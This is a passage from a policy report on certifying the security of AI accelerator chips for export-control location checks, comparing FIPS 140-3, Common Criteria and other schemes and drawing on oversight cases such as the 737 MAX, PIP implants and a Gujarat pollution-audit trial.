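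Moving the secure element onto the main die makes separation much harder, but the evaluation then needs a new product boundary. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, while Ansari describes a proposal for security blocks with fewer than 40,000 each. A laboratory could examine one such block thoroughly, but a boundary drawn tightly around it would again leave out its connection to the rest of the chip. A boundary around the whole die would include that connection, along with billions of transistors that have nothing to do with security. The best compromise is probably a boundary around the secure element, its connections and whatever part of the accelerator responds to it. The designer would then have to keep that part unchanged between generations or pay for a new evaluation.

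### When the firmware changes

A certificate covers only specific versions of a product. BSI's certificate for a family of Infineon chips, valid until July 2030, lists three firmware versions and several versions of some optional software libraries. It does not cover a chip with any other firmware.

When Nvidia fixes a security flaw, the owner of a certified accelerator must either install the fix and run uncertified firmware or keep the certified firmware with its known flaw. A law that required certified firmware without exception would force owners to keep the flaw until the new firmware was certified.

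Common Criteria reduces the problem by letting a maker add minor changes to an existing certificate through a maintenance report, without a full new evaluation, but the results are uneven. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such reports for products in which someone had disclosed a flaw after certification. One maker took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before its product was first certified. Another apparently left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. In several cases the maker argued that the flaw lay outside the product boundary and gave its reasons in a document the public can't see.

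Attestation makes this easier to manage for accelerators than for most products. Every signed report identifies the firmware, so a verifier can tell which chips run a certified version, which have an urgent fix awaiting approval and which run outdated firmware. A rule could accept emergency fixes for, say, 90 days while a laboratory examined them. The certifier would need to do that work on time, and Nvidia would need to label only genuine emergency fixes as emergencies.

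### Certified chips with old flaws

Certified secure chips from Infineon have twice had serious flaws that evaluators missed for years. *Public disclosure*, from the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced a weakness in how some of these chips generated cryptographic keys. It affected chips made as early as 2012, a date that CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) repeats, so the flaw had existed for about five years when it became public in October 2017.

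The chips were certified at EAL5 or above and under the American FIPS 140-2 standard, according to bit-tech (2017). Infineon pointed out in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. That was a fair defence of Infineon's good faith, but it also shows how little the certificate had ruled out.

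CRoCS (2024) counted more than 50 certified products with the flaw, and finding them all was difficult. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider warned EU governments about two products by name. Janovsky and colleagues later traced references from those products' certificates to the chips inside, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's national identity card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. The Estonian government did not learn of the problem until September. Public records also don't show whether a certificate with a short life was withdrawn or was always meant to expire early, so it is hard to tell how certifiers dealt with the affected certificates.

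In September 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in Infineon's chips that they estimated had been there for more than 14 years, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024). In that time, the chips and the faulty library went through about 80 evaluations, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, and nearly 30 rounds of maintenance.

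BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The agency said makers could update some of the affected products, while users of others might have to manage the risk. Exploiting the flaw takes physical access, expensive equipment and skill. That is reassuring for somebody who has lost a security key, but the owner of 10,000 accelerators already has physical access and could easily afford the equipment and skilled staff.

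The 80 evaluations were far from independent chances to find the flaw. Many concerned the same library in slightly different products, and a composite evaluation deliberately avoids repeating earlier work. A long list of certificates for one root of trust should therefore give only a little more confidence than a single one. But when a laboratory finds a flaw before certification, the maker fixes it without the public hearing of it. The two Infineon cases therefore prove that evaluations can miss important flaws, but can't show how many flaws evaluations catch.

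A flaw that certification misses does more harm in a widely used part. CRoCS found that the ten most used certified products were inside 16 per cent of all smartcards with active certificates, and that a cryptographic flaw in such a part would spread to about 70 per cent of the products that depend on it. The supply of accelerators is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide most of the AI computing capacity in use, so one undetected flaw in their root of trust could undermine location checks on much of it.

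Certifiers can remove a certificate from their lists once a flaw invalidates it, and ANSSI's catalogue omits products whose certificates are no longer valid. If BIS made export licences depend on a certificate, its removal could stop new sales within days. It would not affect the accelerators already in Malaysia, and if the flaw was in the silicon, no update could fully repair them. BIS could no longer rely on those chips' replies, even though their owners had done nothing wrong. The licence would need to specify what happens in that case, for example that inspectors visit the affected sites until the operators replace the chips, and who pays for the visits.

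## Security certification schemes that could cover an accelerator

In the summer of 2026 Nvidia obtained a FIPS 140-3 security certificate for an entire accelerator, the H100. FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages or stores keys. The standard does not cover whether a location check works, and the other schemes that could apply each cover something different. The times in the table are rough estimates of how long a first certificate takes.

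| Scheme | What it covers | Who tests | Who signs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | An accredited laboratory | The US and Canadian governments | One and a half to two and a half years |
| Common Criteria, including its EU form | Whatever the maker claims in the security target | A licensed laboratory | A national agency or an approved private body | About a year, often longer |
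| SESIP | The security functions of a chip or platform for connected devices | A licensed laboratory | An approved certification body | Months |
| PSA Certified | The root of trust in a chip for connected devices | An approved laboratory | The scheme's certification body | Months |
| S.A.F.E. | One version of a device's firmware | An approved security company | The same company | Weeks to months |

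The maker pays under all five.

### What FIPS 140-3 checks

The standard has four levels. At every level, a laboratory checks that the module runs approved algorithms correctly and controls access to its keys. Level 2 also requires a feature that reveals tampering, such as an opaque coating that shows damage. Level 3 requires stronger physical protection, and the module must either guard against abnormal voltages and temperatures or pass tests under them. Level 4 requires a casing that detects an attack from any side and wipes the keys.

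The H100 reached Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, Nvidia's consultant on the project. A Level 2 certificate is useful to a bank that wants proof that a rented GPU encrypts its data properly. It would help BIS much less, because Level 2 doesn't require a chip to withstand voltage glitches, and evidence of tampering is useless unless an inspector sees the chip. The standard covers the signature and protected key used to reply to a ping, but not the landmark servers or the distance calculation.

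To get a certificate, the maker hires a laboratory accredited by a NIST programme. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that the laboratory and NIST charge separate fees. The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then validate the results together, as the wording of NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) shows.

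NIST charges $17,000 to review a new Level 2 module, up from $10,000 in 2021. Reviews at the other levels cost between $16,000 and $19,000, and a complex or badly written Level 2 report can add $4,000. Reviewing the entropy source, the circuit that supplies random numbers for making keys, costs another $5,500. Laboratories don't publish their prices, but ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the fees, laboratory work and consultants can easily exceed $200,000 over 18 to 30 months.

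According to NIST's certificate terms (2025), a maker may advertise compliance only while its product uses the validated version, and the US and Canadian governments neither warrant the product nor test its reliability. NIST charges $5,500 to review an ordinary security update and $2,500 to review a fix for a publicly known flaw. A certificate stays on the active list for five years. When the older FIPS 140-2 certificates expired in September 2026, they moved to a historical list. Federal agencies can keep modules on that list in existing systems but cannot buy them for new ones (NIST).

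### Certificates on today's chips

The H100's certificate, number 5446, is the clearest example of a certificate that covers an AI accelerator. Nvidia has also applied for a certificate for a security module in Vera, the processor that accompanies its newest GPUs. The module reached NIST in August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a public archive of NIST's lists. By 24 November it had disappeared from the public list. It may have passed, but it could also be one of the eight entries that NIST's *Modules In Process List* keeps hidden. A certificate for this module would cover part of Vera but not the Rubin GPU beside it.

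No data-centre AI accelerator appears by name on that list, or among the 226 modules that NIST's *IUT List* showed at laboratories on 28 November. The nearest entry is AMD's Versal, a reprogrammable chip with AI circuits in some versions. The list also includes networking and storage modules from the Nitro system in Amazon's cloud servers, and two security controllers from Axiado. These parts may sit in the same rack as an accelerator, but a certificate for them does not cover the accelerator's own keys.

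Product announcements can blur the distinction between certifying software and certifying the hardware it runs on. wolfSSL's *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* concerns a software library that runs on Nvidia's small Jetson boards. The board is only the environment in which the laboratory tests the library, so a pass would not certify the Jetson's root of trust.

The tamper-responding enclosures that could serve as a model for accelerators are going through the same process. NIST's July list included a product from Private Machines, and two IBM security modules were under review in November.

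### The H100 from laboratory to certificate

The H100 illustrates how the certification process works for an accelerator with an embedded root of trust, which NAND Research (2024) describes as the basis of the chip's confidential computing.

The designer first chooses the product boundary. Nvidia's certificate covers the GPU, while the memory makers Micron and Kioxia have submitted security blocks that are only part of a chip. The maker then signs a contract with a laboratory and delivers the module and its documents, which NIST (2016) requires before a product can count as under test. The laboratory tests the module against a fixed set of requirements and sends in its report. Government reviewers send back questions, the laboratory and maker answer them, and the module receives a number on the list of validated products.

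NVIDIA (2022) issued its first product brief for the H100's plug-in card on 30 September 2022. The H100 entered laboratory testing on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, and a later sec-certs snapshot shows it still there in mid-October 2025. On 25 July 2026 it was with the government reviewers, who were resolving comments (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026)). Its certificate, number 5446, was almost certainly issued between 28 July and 5 August, the dates that atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* gives for certificates 5445 and 5461.

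The H100 took about 29 months to go from laboratory to certificate, and 46 months from product brief to certificate. A buyer who installed one in late 2022 and used it for four years had a certified chip for roughly the last two months. By then Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer and brought in $20 billion in the quarter the H100 received its certificate.

The H100 spent at least 20 of the 29 months at the laboratory stage and at most nine and a half with the government reviewers, so the government queue was not the main cause of the delay. Public lists don't show how much of the laboratory stage was spent on testing and how much on Nvidia correcting faults or writing documents.

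### The queue in late 2026

The queue used to be much worse. When the review programme announced emergency measures in February 2024, only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation in about two years, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme began issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), from the laboratory atsec, described the queue as much improved. But Lawlor (2025), from another laboratory, said the measures had not significantly shortened the process, and estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules.

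The list of modules under review has since shrunk from 281 in February 2026, in an earlier snapshot from sec-certs, to 245 in July and 182 on 24 November. A security engine from Amazon's Nitro cards that entered the queue in May 2025 waited 329 days for its review to begin (sec-certs), while Nvidia's Vera module waited 26 days, including the time to process the fee. Of the 12 modules waiting for a reviewer in late November, eight had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all from SK Hynix, had waited between 11 and 16 months, which suggests a problem with those submissions rather than a general delay.

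The review still takes months. SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later the reviewers were still resolving comments on it, even though software has no casing or circuits to examine.

If the next accelerator needs 12 months at a laboratory and six to nine months of review, a designer that starts a year before launch, using sample chips, would get the certificate six to nine months after the first sales. A designer that waits until launch would get it 18 to 21 months after the first sales. Nvidia's recent generations have been about two years apart or slightly less, so the later certificate would arrive just as customers turn to the next chip.

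Drawing the certification boundary around only the root of trust would reduce the cost of certifying later chips. NIST charges $2,500, instead of $17,000, to review a validated security block that the designer has moved unchanged into another chip. A designer that kept the same root of trust for three generations could also avoid most of the repeated testing. However, the certificate would not cover the block's connection to the rest of the accelerator.

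### The fee per chip

The next table uses ABI Research's lower figure of $200,000 for a first certificate and adds four firmware updates a year for five years, at NIST's price of $5,500 each. It excludes the laboratory's charge for each update.

| Cost | Total | Per chip if 10,000 sold | Per chip if 1 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certificate, all costs | $200,000 | $20 | $0.20 |
| of which NIST fees for the module and entropy source | $22,500 | $2.25 | $0.02 |
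| NIST fees for 20 updates | $110,000 | $11 | $0.11 |
| First certificate and updates | $310,000 | $31 | $0.31 |

Certification at this level costs even the small designer about 0.1 per cent of the price of a $25,000 accelerator. It is a tiny part of the $50 million assumed earlier for designing and certifying a secure element.

A rule that kept accelerators off the market for six months until the certificate arrived would cost about $3,100 per chip, or a hundred times the fees, at the earlier value of about $520 for each month of a chip's life. A regulator that wanted certificates should therefore let chips ship once the laboratory has sent in its report, and set a deadline for the certificate. Reviewers might then find a fault in the silicon of chips already abroad. That risk seems acceptable for a first rule that depends on firmware, because the designer can correct firmware later.

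The reviewers could probably handle the extra work. If ten accelerator designers each submitted one module a year, they would add 10 to a list of 182.

### Common Criteria in Europe

Common Criteria can cover what FIPS 140-3 leaves out, because the maker or a protection profile defines the security claims. In a security target, the maker could claim that an accelerator answers only fresh requests, signs only with its own key and resists physical attacks by its owner.

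The European Union runs its own version, the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high". "Substantial" covers products that resist attackers with basic skills and resources, and an accredited private certification body can issue the certificate. "High" covers products that resist more capable attackers. At that level, a national authority or a body it has approved issues the certificate, and the authority must also authorise the laboratory. The hypothetical accelerator that scored 25 points earlier would belong in "high".

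Laboratories quote privately for security evaluations. Roughly, a security chip's first evaluation at a high assurance level costs several hundred thousand euros and takes about a year, and a new kind of product can take considerably longer. An evaluation costing €1 million would add €100 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips, or €1 per chip over a million. The maker also pays the certification body.

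An EUCC certificate normally lasts up to five years. During that time the holder must watch for new flaws, analyse their effect and report serious ones to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the maker has its patching process evaluated along with the product, it can use that process to release an urgent fix without first completing a full new evaluation. This suits accelerators better than the FIPS 140-3 arrangement because it shortens the time during which an owner must choose between certified firmware and safe firmware.

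Certifying a small secure block inside a very large chip has a precedent. In 2019 BSI certified the security processor embedded in a Qualcomm phone chip, the Snapdragon 855, at a level previously associated with smartcards. A protection profile now exists for secure subsystems of this kind and could be the starting point for an accelerator profile, which would need to add the location reply and the connection to the compute die.

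Of the existing schemes, Common Criteria is the best fit for a safeguard that has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. It is the only one covered here that combines security claims written for the specific safeguard with, at its highest levels, in-depth testing against physical attacks. But someone has to write a protection profile setting out those claims, get laboratories and chip designers to agree on it, and have it certified. This could easily take more than a year, and the Commerce Department would have only one year from enactment to finish its first rule under the Chip Security Act.

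### Lighter schemes for connected devices

Two other schemes grew out of complaints that Common Criteria was too slow and expensive for cheap connected products such as thermostats and cameras.

SESIP, from the industry body GlobalPlatform, simplifies Common Criteria and has been a European standard since 2023. At the first of its five levels, the maker assesses its own product and an outside body reviews the result. At the second, a laboratory tries to break into the product without seeing its design, and at the third it does so with access to the source code. The top two levels use the same attack testing as high-level Common Criteria evaluations. A device maker can reuse the certificate of the chip inside its product instead of repeating the chip's tests. SESIP also expects products to have a secure way of installing updates, though each certificate is still for a specific version.

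PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm started with several test laboratories, focuses on the root of trust. Level 1 is a questionnaire that a laboratory checks. Level 2 gives the laboratory about a month to attack the chip's software defences, and Level 3 adds physical attacks. If a maker changes the certified part, it has the laboratory assess the change.

Limiting the testing time keeps the price low and predictable, but the limit suits a thermostat better than an accelerator. Someone who breaks into one thermostat gains little, whereas a smuggler who learns to fake one accelerator's replies might be able to do the same for 10,000, which could justify spending more than a month on the attack. A low-level SESIP or PSA certificate would be reasonable evidence that a designer had avoided elementary mistakes, but it should not be enough for an export licence.

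### S.A.F.E. and Caliptra

The Open Compute Project is an industry group in which large cloud companies and their suppliers share hardware designs. In 2023 it started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Before then, each cloud company might ask a supplier for a separate review of the same firmware.

Under S.A.F.E., the supplier hires a reviewer from an approved list of security companies to look for flaws in the firmware's source code. The supplier fixes what it can. The reviewer then signs a short public report that lists the remaining problems, their severity, and a hash of the exact firmware it examined. No outside authority certifies the result, and there is no pass mark, so each buyer decides whether the remaining problems matter. The price depends on the amount of code and the depth of the review.

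Because these reports include a hash of the reviewed firmware, a verifier could check it against the measurements in a chip's attestation report. A customer could then refuse any accelerator whose firmware no outsider had reviewed. When the firmware changes, the reviewer can look at just the new code, which takes much less time than the H100 spent with NIST.

S.A.F.E. covers firmware but not the silicon it runs on. A firmware review can't show whether someone can extract the key with a probe, or whether the factory gave each chip a different key. S.A.F.E. would work best alongside a hardware certificate, with the certificate covering the slow-changing root of trust and the reviews covering each firmware release.

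Caliptra, sometimes mentioned alongside these schemes, is an open design for a root of trust, not a certification. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it for chip designers to build into their processors. Anyone can inspect its circuit description and code, which is an improvement on the H100, where researchers found undocumented registers.

Open-source code still needs testing in each product. Two chips can contain the same version of Caliptra but differ in how they store secrets, what happens when the voltage drops and whether the rest of the chip can bypass Caliptra. A laboratory that had already studied Caliptra could probably evaluate the second chip faster.

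### The Cyber Resilience Act

These schemes are all voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, will require some form of security assessment for almost every product sold in the EU that contains software or digital hardware. The kind of assessment depends on the product's class.

| Class | Relevant products | Route to market |
|---|---|---|
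| Ordinary | Anything not listed | The maker assesses its own product |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security-related functions | Self-assessment if the maker fully applies a recognised standard, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside assessor, or a recognised EU certificate |
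| Critical | Secure elements, smartcards and devices with security boxes | As for class II, until the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

The maker pays for the assessment and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including the assessment, apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Chips sold earlier are exempt from the assessment unless they are substantially modified, but the reporting duty covers them too. An ordinary security patch does not normally trigger a new assessment.

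A data-centre accelerator with firmware checks, protected keys and encryption would probably fall into class I. The law classifies a product by its core function, which for an accelerator is processing. It could count as a microprocessor or a custom chip, and both are in class I if they have security-related functions. Putting a secure element inside the accelerator should not make the whole product critical, because the law doesn't reclassify a product just for containing a listed component.

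One could argue that a GPU is neither a microprocessor in the law's sense nor a chip built for one specific application, which would leave it in the ordinary class. A manufacturer can assess its own class I chip only if the Commission has formally recognised a standard for it; otherwise the chip needs an outside assessor. European standards bodies had been asked to deliver draft standards for these product types in autumn 2026. An EUCC certificate can replace the assessment only if the Commission approves it for that purpose.

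The border between class I and class II matters most for safeguards against a chip's owner. A 2025 Commission act distinguishes the classes largely by the strength of attack a chip is designed to withstand. Making an accelerator tamper-resistant to satisfy American export rules might move it into class II, and its designer would then lose the option of self-assessment. A tamper-responding enclosure might even count as a security box, which would put the whole device in the critical class. Designers could avoid the extra work by leaving the protection out or by not claiming it.

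The Act would also not cover location checks. It requires makers to protect products against the risks of their intended and foreseeable use, mainly to benefit users and the networks they connect to. A chip could meet every class II requirement without being able to show that its owner had moved it to Shanghai.

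## How safety-critical hardware is checked and who pays the checker

The maker of a security chip usually chooses and pays the laboratory that tests it. Regulators of aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants have been deciding who should check dangerous equipment for much longer, and they have reached different answers.

### Aircraft, cars, medical devices and reactors

| Regime | Who examines | Who pays | Who is liable | After approval |
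|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | The regulator, and manufacturers' staff acting for it | Taxpayers and air travellers for the regulator; the manufacturer for its own staff | The manufacturer; the government is largely immune | Makers report failures; the regulator can order repairs or ground a model |
| Cars, US | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; taxpayers for later spot checks | The manufacturer | The regulator tests cars from dealers and can order recalls |
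| Cars, EU | A testing organisation, for a national authority | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Authorities check production and test cars on sale |
| Medical devices, US | The Food and Drug Administration | The manufacturer through fees, and taxpayers | The manufacturer, with some legal protection for the riskiest devices | Injury reports, factory inspections and recalls |
| Medical devices, EU | A private "notified body", except for low-risk devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and sometimes the notified body | Yearly audits and some unannounced visits |
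| Nuclear plants, US | The regulator | Mostly plant owners, through fees | The plant owner, up to a legal limit | Permanent inspectors at each plant |

Aviation has the closest equivalent to a chip certificate. DO-254, the standard for designing airborne electronics, sorts parts by the worst result of a failure, from level A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. For the critical levels, the developer writes down every requirement and traces it to the design element that meets it and the test that confirms it. At levels A and B, someone other than the designer must also check the work.

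The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-254 as one way to show compliance but does not require it, according to the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), but a company that uses another method must show that it is equally safe and get approval for that product. The Commerce Department could do the same for location checks by naming one accepted test and letting a designer propose another, as long as the designer proved that the alternative was at least as hard to cheat.

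The FAA lacks the staff to examine every design itself. It delegates part of the certification process to manufacturers under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, as Good Morning America reported. The employees who do this work act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

American carmakers certify their own cars. A company declares that a model meets federal safety standards and starts selling it, and the regulator later buys a few cars from dealers and tests them. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262, which covers the electronics, is voluntary. It has four levels, A to D, and calls for an independent assessment at level D, the highest. The assessor may work for the same company, as long as they report to a different department.

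In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, based on tests that the manufacturer pays for. Volkswagen cheated on these tests for years with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. The EU later gave the European Commission the power to test cars already on the market and to fine makers up to €30,000 per car. A chip laboratory that gets all its samples from the designer risks being deceived in a similar way, so it should buy some from ordinary customers.

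The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $500,000 to review a new high-risk medical device and roughly $25,000 for one that resembles a device already on sale. The company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the device and can't take the application to a more lenient agency. In Europe, the company can choose among dozens of private notified bodies, which national authorities license to assess devices.

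American nuclear plants pay for most of their own regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets fees to recover $818.8 million, or 84 per cent of a $971.5 million budget. About $188 million comes from charges for specific work such as reviewing an application, at $337 per hour of staff time. The other $631 million comes from annual fees, including $5.55 million from each of 95 operating reactors.

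Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget first, and the commission then calculates fees to match. If the commission closed one reactor, the other 94 would each pay about $59,000 more and the commission's income would stay the same. It therefore doesn't depend on any single owner's goodwill, whereas a private laboratory can lose a tenth of its revenue when one client leaves.

Fees can still influence how thoroughly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews applications. The 2026 rule, which followed a 2025 presidential order to reform the agency, caps what an applicant pays for some reviews. The commission expects the caps to make costs predictable and reviews more efficient. But once a review reaches the cap, the applicant pays nothing for further questions, so the reviewers have a financial reason to stop asking them.

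### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months, and its Democratic majority's staff published the results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blamed Boeing for the design and the FAA for its oversight and certification, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

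Two of the report's five themes concern how Boeing was checked. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the committee found several cases in which the FAA authorized Boeing employees to act on its behalf and then did not learn of important safety information. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled their own technical experts.

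For example, federal guidelines assume that pilots would take four seconds to react if the software switched on by mistake. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency.

An investigator quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* found it "really striking" that the 737 MAX had complied with FAA regulations despite being unsafe. This suggests that stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

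Delegation may still be a good idea despite the House report. A committee appointed by the transport secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. Aviation had become extremely safe while manufacturers' staff did much of the checking, and they often know a design better than any official could. Congress kept the system in its December 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it and barred companies from pressuring those employees.

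BIS would be in a weaker position than the FAA if it relied on Nvidia's engineers to say whether a location check works. The FAA had its own experts, although managers overruled them, whereas most of the ten employees BIS might gain under the Chip Security Act would handle rules and licences. If BIS does delegate, it should require the designer's staff to hand over every test result, passed or failed, and should have at least a few engineers who can understand them.

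### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. PIP had hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explains, and TÜV had certified that PIP met the rules.

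TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). A French commercial court rejected that defence in 2013 and ordered TÜV to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. An appeal court cleared the company in 2015. France's highest court overturned that ruling in October 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

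The 2018 decision depended on the court's reasoning that further investigation might have shown TÜV that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). TÜV had said that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a notified body must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply.

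A French criminal court convicted PIP's executives of fraud, and the final ruling recognised TÜV as one of the parties they had deceived (Informa Pharma Intelligence, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, 2018). Even so, TÜV could perhaps have caught the deception by comparing two sets of records.

The same comparison would be useful for accelerators. If a server maker bought 8,000 certified secure elements but sold 10,000 servers that were each supposed to contain one, an inspector would know something was wrong without opening any of the servers.

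Liability worked too slowly to be much of a deterrent. French appeal courts reached very different decisions about TÜV in 2021, and France's highest court was still ruling on the case in May 2023, 13 years after sales of the implants stopped, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). One of the 2021 rulings rejected every claim from women who received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). On that timetable, a lawsuit over a chip laboratory's mistake would reach a final verdict about six chip generations later.

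### A trial with 473 factories

Many people draw a general lesson from such cases, which is that a checker will be lenient if the company it checks can choose it and pays it. The reasoning is that a laboratory wants its clients to return, and clients return to laboratories that approve their products. A strict laboratory therefore loses work to a lenient one. The main thing that holds leniency back is the fear of exposure, so it pays only when:

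profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a laboratory would earn $500,000 in profit from a chip designer's future business, and losing its accreditation would cost it $10 million. Being lenient to keep that business is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent.

The two scandals are poor tests of this argument because each had several causes and nobody can rerun them with a different checker. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a much better test, a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

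Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The scheme's safeguards limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, required audit firms to stop auditing a plant after three years, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

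The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
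- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system near the end of the trial, to measure how honest its auditors were. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

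The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. This is strong evidence that the rules, not the auditors' character, caused the drop in false reports.

Plants also polluted less once the reports were more truthful, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

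The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For instance, higher fees without repeat checks would let auditors keep the extra money without doing more work.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as auditors and repeat checkers learning to collude.

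Gujarat's regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also describes the adoption of random assignment. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the trial as a success, and neither account gives comparable results for the permanent system.

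India's national government has adopted only part of the trial's package. Environmental rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors, but also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company responsible for the project. They leave audit fees to later guidelines and don't set a rate for repeat checks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises them for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority. A chip regulator that copied only the random assignment would lose much of what made the package work.

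### The same design for chip laboratories

| Part of the trial | Equivalent for an accelerator |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A public agency draws a qualified laboratory by lot |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Designers pay into a fund, which pays laboratories at a fixed monthly rate |
| Repeat checks on 20 per cent of readings | A second team repeats a random fifth of the attacks, on chips bought from customers |
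| Bonus for accuracy | A bonus for finding flaws that the agency has planted |

The fund should pay laboratories for each month of work, rather than the flat fee that Gujarat paid its pollution auditors. Unlike a pollution audit, an attack on a chip has no natural end, so a laboratory on a flat fee would make the most money by giving up early. The fund should also require a minimum effort, probably more than the three person-months that ENISA suggests for a secure chip.

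Repeat checks are also harder to interpret for chip security than for chimney emissions. Two teams that measure the same chimney a week apart should get roughly the same readings. If one laboratory finds a way into a chip and another doesn't, the second may have been lazy, unlucky or less skilled. If neither finds a way in, both may have missed the same flaw.

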